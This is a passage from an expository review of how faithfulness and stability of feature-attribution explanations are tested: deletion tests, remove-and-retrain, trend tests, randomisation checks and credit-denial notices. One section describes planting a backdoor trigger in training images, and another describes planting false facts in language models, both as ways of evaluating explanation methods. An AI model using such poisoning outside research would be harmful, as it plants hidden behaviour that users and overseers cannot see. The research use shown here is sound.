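- For setting single features to zero, the best numbers are the falls in score on removing each feature alone.
- For removing sets of features with a particular weighting by size, the best numbers are the Shapley values.
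- For moving every feature to the baseline at once, any attribution that adds up to the difference in output is equally good, including Integrated Gradients and LRP.

Yeh and colleagues present infidelity as a framework that unites these methods. A low infidelity is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness until someone has justified the distribution of changes. For images, Yeh and colleagues justify removing whole squares by pointing out that removing scattered pixels loses almost no information, because the neighbouring pixels show nearly the same thing.

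### What the measures have in common

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) showed in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a different attribution can score best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They constructed a model with four features and compared three attributions for one input, using the top two features of each attribution as its rationale.

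| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Adding a feature never lowers this model's score, so the conflict doesn't depend on erratic behaviour.

To locate such conflicts, Shanklin and colleagues describe any test of this kind by three choices:

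- Comparisons: which altered inputs the tester sets beside the original, and how often each one occurs.
- Response: what the model's scores on the two inputs must be like to count in the explanation's favour.
- Combination: how the tester turns the results of all the comparisons into one number, for example by averaging them.

For infidelity, the comparisons are the random changes I, the response is a small squared error between the predicted and actual fall, and the combination is an average. Comprehensiveness makes one comparison, between the input and the same input without the rationale, and counts a large fall as favourable. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures in this form, without changing how any of them ranks explanations, and sorted them into three groups.

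| Group | What a faithful explanation should do | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Its numbers predict or track the changes in score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Altering the features it identifies moves the score | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, prediction gap on important features |
| Retained support and invariance | Keeping those features keeps the score high, or altering the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

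Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features and correlates the fall in score with the sum of each set's attributions. The area over the perturbation curve is the average fall in score as the top-ranked features are removed one by one. The two prediction gaps disturb features, typically by adding random noise, and measure the absolute change in score.

The framework covers attributions and rationales for single outputs of a fixed model. It leaves out tests that retrain the model after removing features.

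### Whether faithfulness is one requirement

Shanklin and colleagues argue in four steps that "faithfulness" is a single requirement with a gap in it, although the eight conflicting measures might suggest that the word has no definite meaning.

1. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and nobody can judge accuracy except against a definite claim.
2. An attribution or a rationale does not fix its own claim. The rationale "mismatched link" could mean that the flag depended on the link or that the link was enough for a flag. An attribution could be forecasting changes in score, ranking the features or merely picking out the top few.
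3. The general requirement does not fix the claim either. It says only that whatever the explanation claims must be true of the model's behaviour.
4. Something else therefore has to supply the claim, and the purpose of the explanation is the natural source.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had already called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete". They proposed requiring that an explanation give the true causes of the model's decision and that those causes match what people take the explanation to mean. Shanklin and colleagues agree with this criticism, but ask what would justify reading a particular claim into an explanation.

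The argument is convincing for the phishing email, because the rationale {L} alone could mean either "the link was enough for a flag", which is true, or "the flag depended on the link", which is false. A developer could remove the ambiguity by printing the intended sentence next to the highlighted link.

There are two other readings of the disagreement. One is that faithfulness is a contested concept, like fairness, and that rival camps disagree about what the word means. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight measures share a standard, since each tests a claim against the model's scores. But their framework admits only tests that use those scores, so the measures share a standard partly because of how they were selected. Someone who thinks that faithfulness concerns the internal process would reject that standard and say that the two phishing classifiers need different explanations.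 The reply therefore works for disputes among tests of behaviour, but does not resolve whether faithfulness concerns behaviour or process. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that the readings can be true together, and limit their conclusion to explanations of behaviour.

Some disagreements between measures may instead come from measurement error. Two measures could both assess the same underlying faithfulness imperfectly, just as two thermometers can disagree about one temperature. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two tests of whether language models' self-explanations are faithful. On one set of questions, the tests gave opposite results in 48% of cases, averaged over four models. That figure alone doesn't show whether the tests were faulty or were testing different claims.

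Shanklin and colleagues argue that each measure in their framework defines a different quantity. The toy email partly supports this, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency conflict even though its numbers come from a known formula with no estimation. But this isn't decisive, since both measures could still be imperfect gauges of the same quantity, just as two exams marked without error can be imperfect gauges of the same ability. Step 2 of the argument gives stronger support. If a rationale can express two different claims, one true and one false, there is no single hidden quantity for both measures to estimate.

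### The reasons US lenders must give

Shanklin and colleagues try their approach on a case where the law sets the purpose of the explanation. A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice, which states the principal reasons or says that the applicant has a right to them. Congress wanted the duty to give reasons to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants improve their records or correct errors in them.

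*Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule, requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and to include every factor that was a principal reason. This amounts to a legal requirement of faithfulness. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. The bureau sets no fixed number of reasons but warns that more than four are unlikely to help. In 2025 it withdrew its guidance on applying the rule to complex algorithms, but the requirement still stands.

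*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to choose which reasons a lender lists in the notice it sends when it denies credit. The work was done at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the method. The model's score is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of default and the probability of no default. The lender picks a reference profile that the model would approve, then uses Shapley values, with that profile as the baseline, to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's among the factors. The factors with the largest values go in the notice. Closely related factors, such as several counts of late payments, are treated as one.

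In one example, a model declines any applicant whose probability of default exceeds 25%. One applicant had a probability of 29.4%. The length of that applicant's credit history accounted for 59% of the difference from the reference, and recent credit inquiries accounted for 36%, so those two factors would be the reasons for declining the application.

Shanklin and colleagues express this procedure in terms of their three choices: the comparisons, the response and the combination. Each comparison replaces a group of the applicant's factors with the values from a reference profile. The response pairs the resulting fall in log-odds with the share of the notice's factors in that group, and a correlation combines the results. With suitable weights on the groups, this ranks notices of equal length exactly as the bank's procedure does. Shanklin and colleagues then examine two choices within the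 comparisons, the reference profile and the treatment of factors that interact, and leave the response and the combination for later work.

They conclude that the setting justifies a reference close to the standard for approval. A notice explains why the lender declined the application rather than approving it, and applicants who want to qualify next time need to know where they fell short. One of the two selection methods that the CFPB describes also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. This legal reason is weaker than the other two, because the CFPB's second method compares the applicant with all applicants. The rule therefore permits a reference near the cut-off but does not require one. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their example sets every factor at its 75th percentile, which gives a profile with a 1.6% probability of default, far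 below the 25% cut-off.

Even among references near the cut-off, the choice of reference can change the explanation. Sudjianto and Burakov compared simulated declined applicants with two groups of people who had only just passed, one drawn at random and one chosen for similarity to the applicant. The leading reason for the decline differed between the two comparisons for 32% of the applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulation changed the leading reason for only about 7%, so the choice of comparison group mattered more than the model's errors.

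One applicant, chosen as an extreme case, had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of their credit limit. Compared with the random group, the applicant had a gap of 1.76 in log-odds. Late payment contributed 1.87 to that gap and credit use contributed −0.07, while other factors partly offset this. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but they used only 27% of their limits on average. Compared with that group, credit use contributed 1.14 and late payment 0.61. Both groups fit the argument for a reference near the cut-off, but the main reason given to the applicant would depend on which group was used.

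There is no settled way to treat factors that interact. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high use of credit together raise the log-odds by 4, though neither raises them alone. Late payments and inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5. The bank's procedure assigns 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the use of credit would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the high use of credit was a reporting error, nothing in the notice would lead the applicant to check it. A notice with four reasons would name all four factors here, but the problem could return with a record that has more factors.

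Splitting the joint effect avoids counting the same 4 in full for two factors. This suits a notice meant to divide responsibility for the gap, but the rule doesn't specify that purpose. Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone is not a safe replacement, because when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with the link and the urgent wording, changing only one has no effect and the notice would name neither.

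## Tests of the faithfulness measures

In the phishing example, removing a feature from an email always produced another of the sixteen possible emails, and the formula scores all of them. But a photograph with a fifth of its pixels blanked out is unlike anything in a model's training data, and learned models can behave erratically on unfamiliar inputs. The model's score may fall because the altered image is strange, even if the missing pixels did not matter to the original output. A good result on a deletion test therefore does not by itself show that an explanation is faithful.

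### Unfamiliar inputs

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be. They trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It classified 76.68% of unaltered test images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each test image's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the images, but the original model couldn't use it because it had never seen such images.

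The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used the test to rank more than 15 attribution methods, and the ranking changed when they used different fill-ins, such as a constant colour, random noise or shuffled neighbouring pixels. They proved that this happens even with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. If two features have weights 3 and 1 and values 1 and 5, setting each to zero lowers the score by 3 and 5, so the second looks more important. Adding 0.5 to each changes the score by 1.5 and 0.5, so the first looks more important. For any linear model, Integrated Gradients is among the best possible methods when the fill-in is zero, and plain gradients are among the best when noise is added.

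Insertion rankings were more stable than deletion rankings across eleven fill-ins, but this stability comes from a flaw in the test. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill-in, and 80% of a method's score comes from images that are still far from anything in the training data. The highest-scoring methods are those that bring the image closer to the training data in the fewest steps. Most of the deletion score comes from images more like the training data, which supports the earlier argument for preferring deletion, despite its less stable rankings.

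An ideal fill-in would remove the information in a region and leave an image similar to those the model was trained on. None of the existing fill-ins that Picard and colleagues tested did both, and the ones that removed more information produced less typical images. With most of the existing fill-ins, the model confidently predicted a class even when the whole image was fill-in. They then generated a fill-in for each model by adjusting an image until it activated no features in the layer just before the output. This improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

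### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid this problem. The experimenter uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top 10%, say, with the average colour, and trains a new model from scratch on the altered images. If the new model is much less accurate than the original, the method found pixels that carried important information. The drop can't be due to unfamiliar inputs, because the new model was trained on images altered in the same way.

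One test of retraining the model after deleting features used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. The worst possible ranking puts the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, deleting features in that order quickly lowered accuracy, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

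The standard methods did poorly on photographs. Across three collections of images, removing the pixels that gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation ranked highest reduced the accuracy of retrained models less than removing random pixels did. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute attributions for several noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared attributions, while VarGrad takes their variance.

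ROAR tests a different model from the one that the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. For the phishing classifier, an accurate explanation ranks the link and the wording above the logo, which the classifier ignores. But where copied logos are a sign of phishing, a model retrained without the link and the wording can learn to use the logo. The drop in accuracy would then understate how much the original classifier depended on the two deleted features. Where a model is known to ignore certain features, Hooker and colleagues recommend hiding them before retraining, but nobody has a list of such features for a large network.

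Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, constructed a case where only one of two features predicts the answer and the model may rely on either. ROAR wrongly gives a better score to an attribution that always marks the predictive feature, even when the model relies on the other, than to one that shows which feature the model relies on.

They also found that ROAR scores depend on the shape of the deleted region. On photographs of 200 bird species, retrained models reached 71% accuracy when half of each image's pixels were deleted at random, but only 28% when the deleted half was a randomly placed rectangle. Neither deletion uses any information about a model. Song and colleagues then blurred the attribution maps of several methods before running ROAR. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the model, but it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons.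 It also did so in 78 of 81 comparisons using ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce how much the retrained model can learn from the shape of the deleted region.

This casts some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered over the image. In the later experiments, a simple measure of the blurriness of a method's maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. The two methods may still be more faithful than the rest, but their ROAR scores are weak evidence that they are.

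### When random deletion wins

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, found the problem with deletion tests in security classifiers as well. One of their examples is a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code. It gave a short piece of code a 100% probability of being vulnerable. They then deleted 20% of the words, choosing them in three ways:

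| How they chose the words | Probability afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Highest gradients | 27.67% | 72.33 points |
| Highest Integrated Gradients | 27.61% | 72.39 points |
| At random | 11.87% | 88.13 points |

Judged by the deletion test, the random choice is the best explanation of the three. He and colleagues call this "random dominance".

The same pattern appeared beyond that one piece of code. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, two collections of colour photographs, all the methods scored about the same on the deletion test and two related tests, and random deletion beat most of them. The tests did separate good methods from bad ones on MNIST, a simple collection of handwritten digits. The problem was milder for text and security data, though it still appeared with Android malware and the vulnerability detector.

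Unfamiliar inputs are the likely cause. He et al. ran a detector of unusual images on CIFAR-10. It flagged 10% of the original test images, 64% of the images after deletion of their top features, and nearly 100% of the images that showed only the top features on a black background. In security data, deletion also biases the verdict toward benign. Random deletions often made a malicious input look benign, but blanking out features did not make a benign input look malicious. In the Android data, for instance, a blank stands for an instruction that does nothing.

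### Trend tests

An alternative from He and colleagues is to follow a model through a series of changes with known effects and check whether the explanations change accordingly. Two of their three trend tests use a backdoor, a pattern planted in the training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. For images, they put a small white square in the corner of 5% of the training pictures.

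- Evolving model with backdoor: the experimenter trains a clean model further on data that include the backdoor, and saves copies along the way. Each copy receives the same picture with the white square. As training proceeds, the probability of the planted answer rises, and a faithful explanation should include more of the square among its top 10% of features. The score is the correlation between the two series. In the example that He and colleagues plot, gradients scored 0.979 and LIME 0.607.
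- Partial trigger: the backdoored model stays fixed, and the experimenter reveals the square in steps from 10% to 100%. The score is again the correlation between the probability of the planted answer and the share of the square that the explanation picks out. In their example, Integrated Gradients scored 0.948 and gradients −0.880.
- Evolving model: this test has no backdoor. During ordinary training, the model's error changes quickly at first and then settles, and the features that an explanation ranks highest should settle with it. The score is the correlation between the two rates of change. In their example, gradients scored 0.814 and Kernel SHAP, which estimates SHAP values by sampling, scored 0.286.

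One trend test is not enough, since in these examples gradients get a nearly perfect score on one test and a strongly negative score on another. He and colleagues weighted the three tests equally and looked for methods that did well on all of them.

The tests also have weaknesses. Correlation doesn't measure the overall level of coverage, so an explanation could score close to 1 even if its coverage of the square rose only from 1% to 5%. The partial-trigger test might also give a high score to a method that only marks bright patches, because more of the square becomes visible at each step. The first test avoids this problem by keeping the picture the same while the model changes.

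He and colleagues applied the tests to ten methods: gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP, SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared, VarGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared combined with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares the network's activity with its activity on a reference input) and Occlusion (which slides a blank patch across the input). The table gives the averages they report for the leading methods over the three tests.

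| Data | Integrated Gradients | Combination | Other leading methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.82 | 0.86 | Occlusion 0.75 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.62 | 0.71 | Occlusion 0.71 |
| Film reviews | 0.82 | 0.49 | SmoothGrad 0.75, VarGrad 0.72, SmoothGrad-Squared 0.68, DeepLIFT 0.50 |
| PDF malware | Not among the leaders | 0.63 | Gradients 0.66 |
| Vulnerable code | 0.45 | 0.30 | None |

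LIME and Kernel SHAP did worst on Tiny ImageNet. On text, code and Android malware, methods with access to the network's internals generally beat methods that only query it. The kind of data affected the scores more than the size of the network did. LIME's scores rose as He and colleagues increased the number of image segments and altered copies it used, up to about 70 segments and 500 copies. A low score for LIME may therefore reflect its settings.

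He and colleagues conclude that the combination is the most consistent method. That is fair as a comparison among the ten methods, but the scores for vulnerable code are low. On the paper's scale, a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 is small, so even the best methods tracked that model only loosely.

### Randomising the model

An older check also changes the model instead of the input. If an explanation describes what a model has learned, destroying what the model learned should change the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the attribution map at each stage with the original. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. Such a network matches the shuffled labels on over 95% of its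 training images but does no better than chance on new ones, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Gradients passed both checks, as did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation and a method that combines it with Grad-CAM failed. Their maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a fixed filter that outlines shapes in a picture without using a model. An outline can look like a good explanation because it falls on the object a person would expect the model to use.

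The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the experimenters kept the signs in the map, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the class. Without the signs, the map still resembled the original after many layers had been randomised, but with them, the correlation with the original dropped to zero almost at once.

Later work showed that the checks are less decisive than they first appeared. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. In that case, a good method should produce similar maps for both networks. They therefore designed tasks in which the right map would differ from a random network's. In one task, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined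 the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, and both it and plain gradients highlighted the correct object. Yona and Greenfeld still agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but they worry that a properly designed check may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between methods.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the check favors random noise because it gives good scores to maps that change a lot. They proved that maps of pure noise get close to the best possible score on the usual measure of similarity. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may be part of the reason gradients pass the check.

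The other problem is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no version of the upper layers can respond to it, and a faithful explanation will still mark the grass as irrelevant. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around the randomised layers. In ResNet-34, which has such connections, the scores for the 1,000 classes after randomising a layer were still clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful explanation should then stay partly the same, and a method could only do better on the test by becoming less faithful.

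Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better than gradients and Integrated Gradients in a test that covered parts of the image with blurred patches. Randomisation ranks these methods in the reverse order. This evidence is weaker, because covering parts of an image gives the model unfamiliar inputs, and several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP. The argument about noise does not depend on this comparison.

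Researchers now tend to use randomisation as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it to complement other checks and cites its shortcomings. The paper reports that after the last three layers of a network were randomised, the maps from one of its own methods had a similarity of about 0.99 to the originals. Such a high similarity needs explaining, but given the test's shortcomings, it does not settle whether the method is unfaithful. Methods for interpreting a network's internal features have also failed tests on random networks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes.

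### Models with a planted reason

In the espresso and white square experiments, the experimenters knew why the model gave its answer because they had arranged it. He et al. used the same approach to check their own tests. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes pasted onto coasts and cats pasted into bedrooms. It recognised backgrounds without objects 90% of the time but objects without backgrounds only 58% of the time, barely better than chance. They concluded that a faithful map should mark mainly the background. The maps from the combined method had a similarity of 0.81 to the background region, against 0.25 for Integrated Gradients. The combined method also did better on the trend tests for this model.

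This supports the trend tests, but it is only one comparison between two methods. The known answer is not perfectly clear either. When He and colleagues swapped the backgrounds, the model followed the background in about 65% of the images, so the object must have influenced many of the rest. Integrated Gradients marked both the sky and the aeroplane, so its explanation may be less wrong than its score suggests.

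For language models, researchers can plant a reason by changing what the model takes to be a fact. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, used this to test seven measures of whether a self-explanation is faithful. One version of a model might learn that Berlin is the capital of France, and another that London is. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both should answer no, but for different reasons. A sound measure applied to the Berlin version should give "Berlin is the capital of France" a higher score than "London is the capital of France". Zaman and Srivastava count how often that happens:

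diagnosticity = share of pairs in which the faithful explanation gets the higher score

Zaman and Srivastava tested the seven measures on two models and four kinds of question, including fact-checking and object counting. One measure inserts a random word and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. Another cuts the model's written reasoning short and checks whether the answer stays the same. All seven often failed to beat a random baseline. Measures that gave a graded score did better than those that gave a yes or no. Part of that gap may arise because the formula counts a tie as a failure, and a yes-or-no measure will often give both explanations the same result.

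In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava planted facts by stating them in the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. The test therefore assumes that the model used the planted fact. If the model used other knowledge instead, the explanation meant to be faithful would be wrong too, so they examined how reliable the edits were.

A method that misses a single strong reason planted in a known place is unlikely to find subtler reasons in an ordinary model. Finding the planted reason is weaker evidence about how the method performs on ordinary models. He et al. recommend triggers with a constant position, size and pattern, since the test works only if the model learns the trigger well, whereas an ordinary classifier may base its answer on hundreds of weak features, or on features that can replace each other, like the link and the urgent wording. Planting a reason can also change the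 model. One of their triggers reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from about 95% to 88%.

The ranking of methods doesn't carry over reliably from one model to another either. Integrated Gradients did best on the film reviews but badly on the aeroplanes and cats. Someone explaining a particular malware classifier would learn more by planting a backdoor in a copy of it and testing the methods on that copy than by looking up which method did best on photographs.

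### Where comparisons of the measures agree

Recent comparisons have found that different measures rank the same methods differently. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that the rankings from ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually disagree, and attributes part of this to unfamiliar inputs. An earlier group had proposed a combined score to remove the dependence on the fill-in, but Picard and colleagues found that it did not fully work when they tested more methods and fill-ins. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology and concluded that measures for image attributions do not all measure the same kind of faithfulness.

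The studies also repeatedly find that explanations containing no information about the model can score well. Random words scored best on a deletion test, noise did well under randomisation, and random rectangles did well under ROAR. A related problem is that some measures check a property that a method has by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some evaluations score attributions by whether they add up to the difference in output. Integrated Gradients passes such a test trivially.

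There is much less agreement about which explanation methods are faithful. Integrated Gradients did worse than random deletion under ROAR but was among the best methods in most of the trend tests. Squaring and averaging the attributions of noisy copies of the input did well under both. That agreement is more encouraging because ROAR and the trend tests have little in common, although the ROAR result may be partly due to blurriness.

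Song and colleagues advise against ranking methods by ROAR alone and suggest reporting how blurry the maps are alongside the scores. A similar precaution would help with any deletion test. Before crediting an explanation with a 72-point fall in the score, an evaluator can delete the same number of features at random, several times, and measure how far the score falls.

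## Stability across runs, inputs and methods

Tests of faithfulness usually judge one explanation at a time, but the same method can explain the same output differently from one run to the next. Papers use the word "stability" for three different comparisons:

- Run stability: one method explains the same input twice.
- Input stability: one method explains two nearly identical inputs.
- Method agreement: two methods explain the same input.

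*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) defines stability in yet another way, calling a rationale stable if showing the model a few more features doesn't change its prediction. This is close to sufficiency, so it is really a test of faithfulness.

### The same method run twice

LIME switches off random parts of the input, so its results vary between runs. Results from most versions of SHAP vary too, because they replace the features they treat as unknown with values from a sample of other records, called the background. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that denied someone a loan with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features, while another run with the same model and applicant ranked savings, checking account and credit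 history at the top.

The usual measure of run stability is the overlap between the top k features. If A and B are the two sets of top features, then

feature agreement = (number of features in both A and B) / k

Jaccard distance = 1 − (number in both A and B) / (number in A or B)

Feature agreement comes from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and Hwang and colleagues use the Jaccard distance. The two loan explanations share no features, so their agreement is 0 and their distance is 1. If a third run ranks loan duration first, credit amount second and savings third, it shares two features with the first run, and their agreement is 2/3. These two runs name four different features in total, so their Jaccard distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A stricter measure, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in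 both lists. If the first run ranked its features in the order given above, both shared features are in different positions in the third run, and the rank agreement is 0.

Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times on each record, with 100 background records per run. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs.

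The result depends heavily on the measure. Almost no pair of runs differed by more than a reference level for random variation when the difference was measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of numbers. When it was measured by the overlap of the top three features, between 10% and 65% of pairs exceeded the reference level on the large credit dataset, depending on the model and on how SHAP chose its background. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features have nearly equal importance, so a slight change in the numbers reorders them. In such cases the format is partly at fault, because a list of three features hides that the fourth mattered almost as much.

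One version of SHAP replaces the random background with averages of clusters of similar records. Its results vary much less between runs, but it estimates a different quantity because the background has changed. Hwang and colleagues compared its results with those from SHAP using all the training data as the background. For a decision tree on the credit data, the top three features differed by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random backgrounds.

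Rerunning a method also shows how large a change in its explanations must be to exceed the variation between runs. Patel (*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, 2026) trained a model to predict income from census records, then replaced exact ages with three, five or ten age bands, drawn in two ways. The importance that SHAP gave to age changed by more than the variation between reruns in all six conditions, but for LIME this was true in only two. Without the reruns, the other four changes might have looked like effects of the age bands. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeats, although Patel did not give the two methods equal computing budgets.

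No single figure describes how stable SHAP is across runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP's attributions almost identical on every run for two datasets. When there are few features, an experimenter can also use every subset of them instead of sampling. Krishna and colleagues used all 128 subsets of seven features, which gives exact Shapley values for a fixed background.

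### Nearly identical inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure input stability by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input. If e(x) is the attribution for input x, then

instability at x = largest value of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over inputs x′ close to x

The double bars stand for straight-line distance. An instability of 0 means the explanation is the same throughout the neighbourhood. No particular value is good in itself, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the measure only to compare methods.

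One test used a photograph of a bull mastiff, altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The model's probability for the correct breed went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map looked very different. Overall, methods that only query the model, such as LIME, were less stable than methods that use its gradients.

This comparison mixes input stability with run stability. Suppose two runs of LIME on the same input differ by 0.05. If the experimenter compares two inputs that are 0.01 apart, that noise alone gives a ratio of 5. Measuring the variation between reruns first, as Patel did, would separate the two.

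### Whether a good explanation must be stable

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give two reasons for wanting input stability. First, an explanation that is valid around an input should stay roughly constant near that input. Second, people may want to use the explanation in place of the model for similar inputs, which works only if the explanation still applies to them.

Both reasons assume that the model treats similar inputs in similar ways, which the phishing classifier does not always do. Adding urgent wording to an email with a mismatched link makes the link redundant. An attribution that measures how much the score falls when the link is removed must then change sharply, even though the score itself does not. Yeh and colleagues also point out that a constant explanation gets the best possible result on a measure of this kind but reveals nothing about the model.

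Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recognised that the model itself may be unstable. They describe an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, to a degree that varies between images. Someone debugging the classifier needs an explanation that includes the noise, but someone studying the objects in the pictures may prefer one that includes only the parts the model uses consistently, which is more stable because it leaves out some of what the model did.

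Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour changes. They propose dividing the percentage change in the explanation by the change in the model's output or internal activity, instead of by the change in the input. Dividing by the change in output would not help with the phishing emails, because adding the urgent wording leaves the score unchanged. Dividing by the change in internal activity would help if the urgent wording changed how the model processed the emails. This version requires access to the model's internals, and it could rate an explanation as stable even if the explanation changes in response to internal activity that has no effect on the output.

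No method was completely stable in their tests, but the most stable was SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Such averaging does not always reduce faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues found that a moderate amount usually improved stability and reduced infidelity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the real conflict is between accuracy at one input and average accuracy over its neighbourhood. An applicant denied a loan needs accuracy about that one decision, while an auditor may care more about how the model treats similar applicants.

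Stability also matters in the model itself, because knowing that a model changes slowly can let an explanation of one output reveal something about its other outputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the output alone left open. They proved that a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because two such functions can have the same score and gradient at one point but behave completely differently nearby. The same gradient becomes informative if people know that the model's scores and gradients change only slowly. Similarly, SHAP values for a decision tree are uninformative if the tree can have any depth and informative if it must be shallow.

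Günther and colleagues therefore suggest giving people information about the model's stability along with the explanation. Explanations of complex models can still help with debugging, where even an inconclusive hint can be worth following. But an applicant who receives only a list of factors cannot safely infer from it how the model would treat a slightly different application.

### Whether robustness supports faithfulness

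Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that making explanations robust and reproducible is a step towards making them faithful. A method's findings may be noise if it identifies different mechanisms on different runs. An explanation that still holds when the inputs change is more likely to describe what the model uses.

One example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose a single neuron determines the gender, and in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest that the model is biased, or to men, which would not. Both interpretations fit every training sentence. Sentences about female doctors, or about men in other jobs, could show which is right.

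This is a good argument for testing explanations on new inputs, but that is a stricter requirement than stability. Repeating the analysis on the training sentences would give the same result every time without showing which of the two interpretations is right. Lee and colleagues accept this, and call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient. The two interpretations lead to different predictions about new sentences, so testing those predictions can decide between them.

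The argument also works better for general claims about a model than for explanations of single outputs. For example, the claim that a mismatched link adds nothing to an email with urgent wording is true of the phishing classifier for every email, even though adding urgent wording changes the link's attribution. A general claim that holds across inputs can therefore require attributions that vary between them.

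### Different methods on the same input

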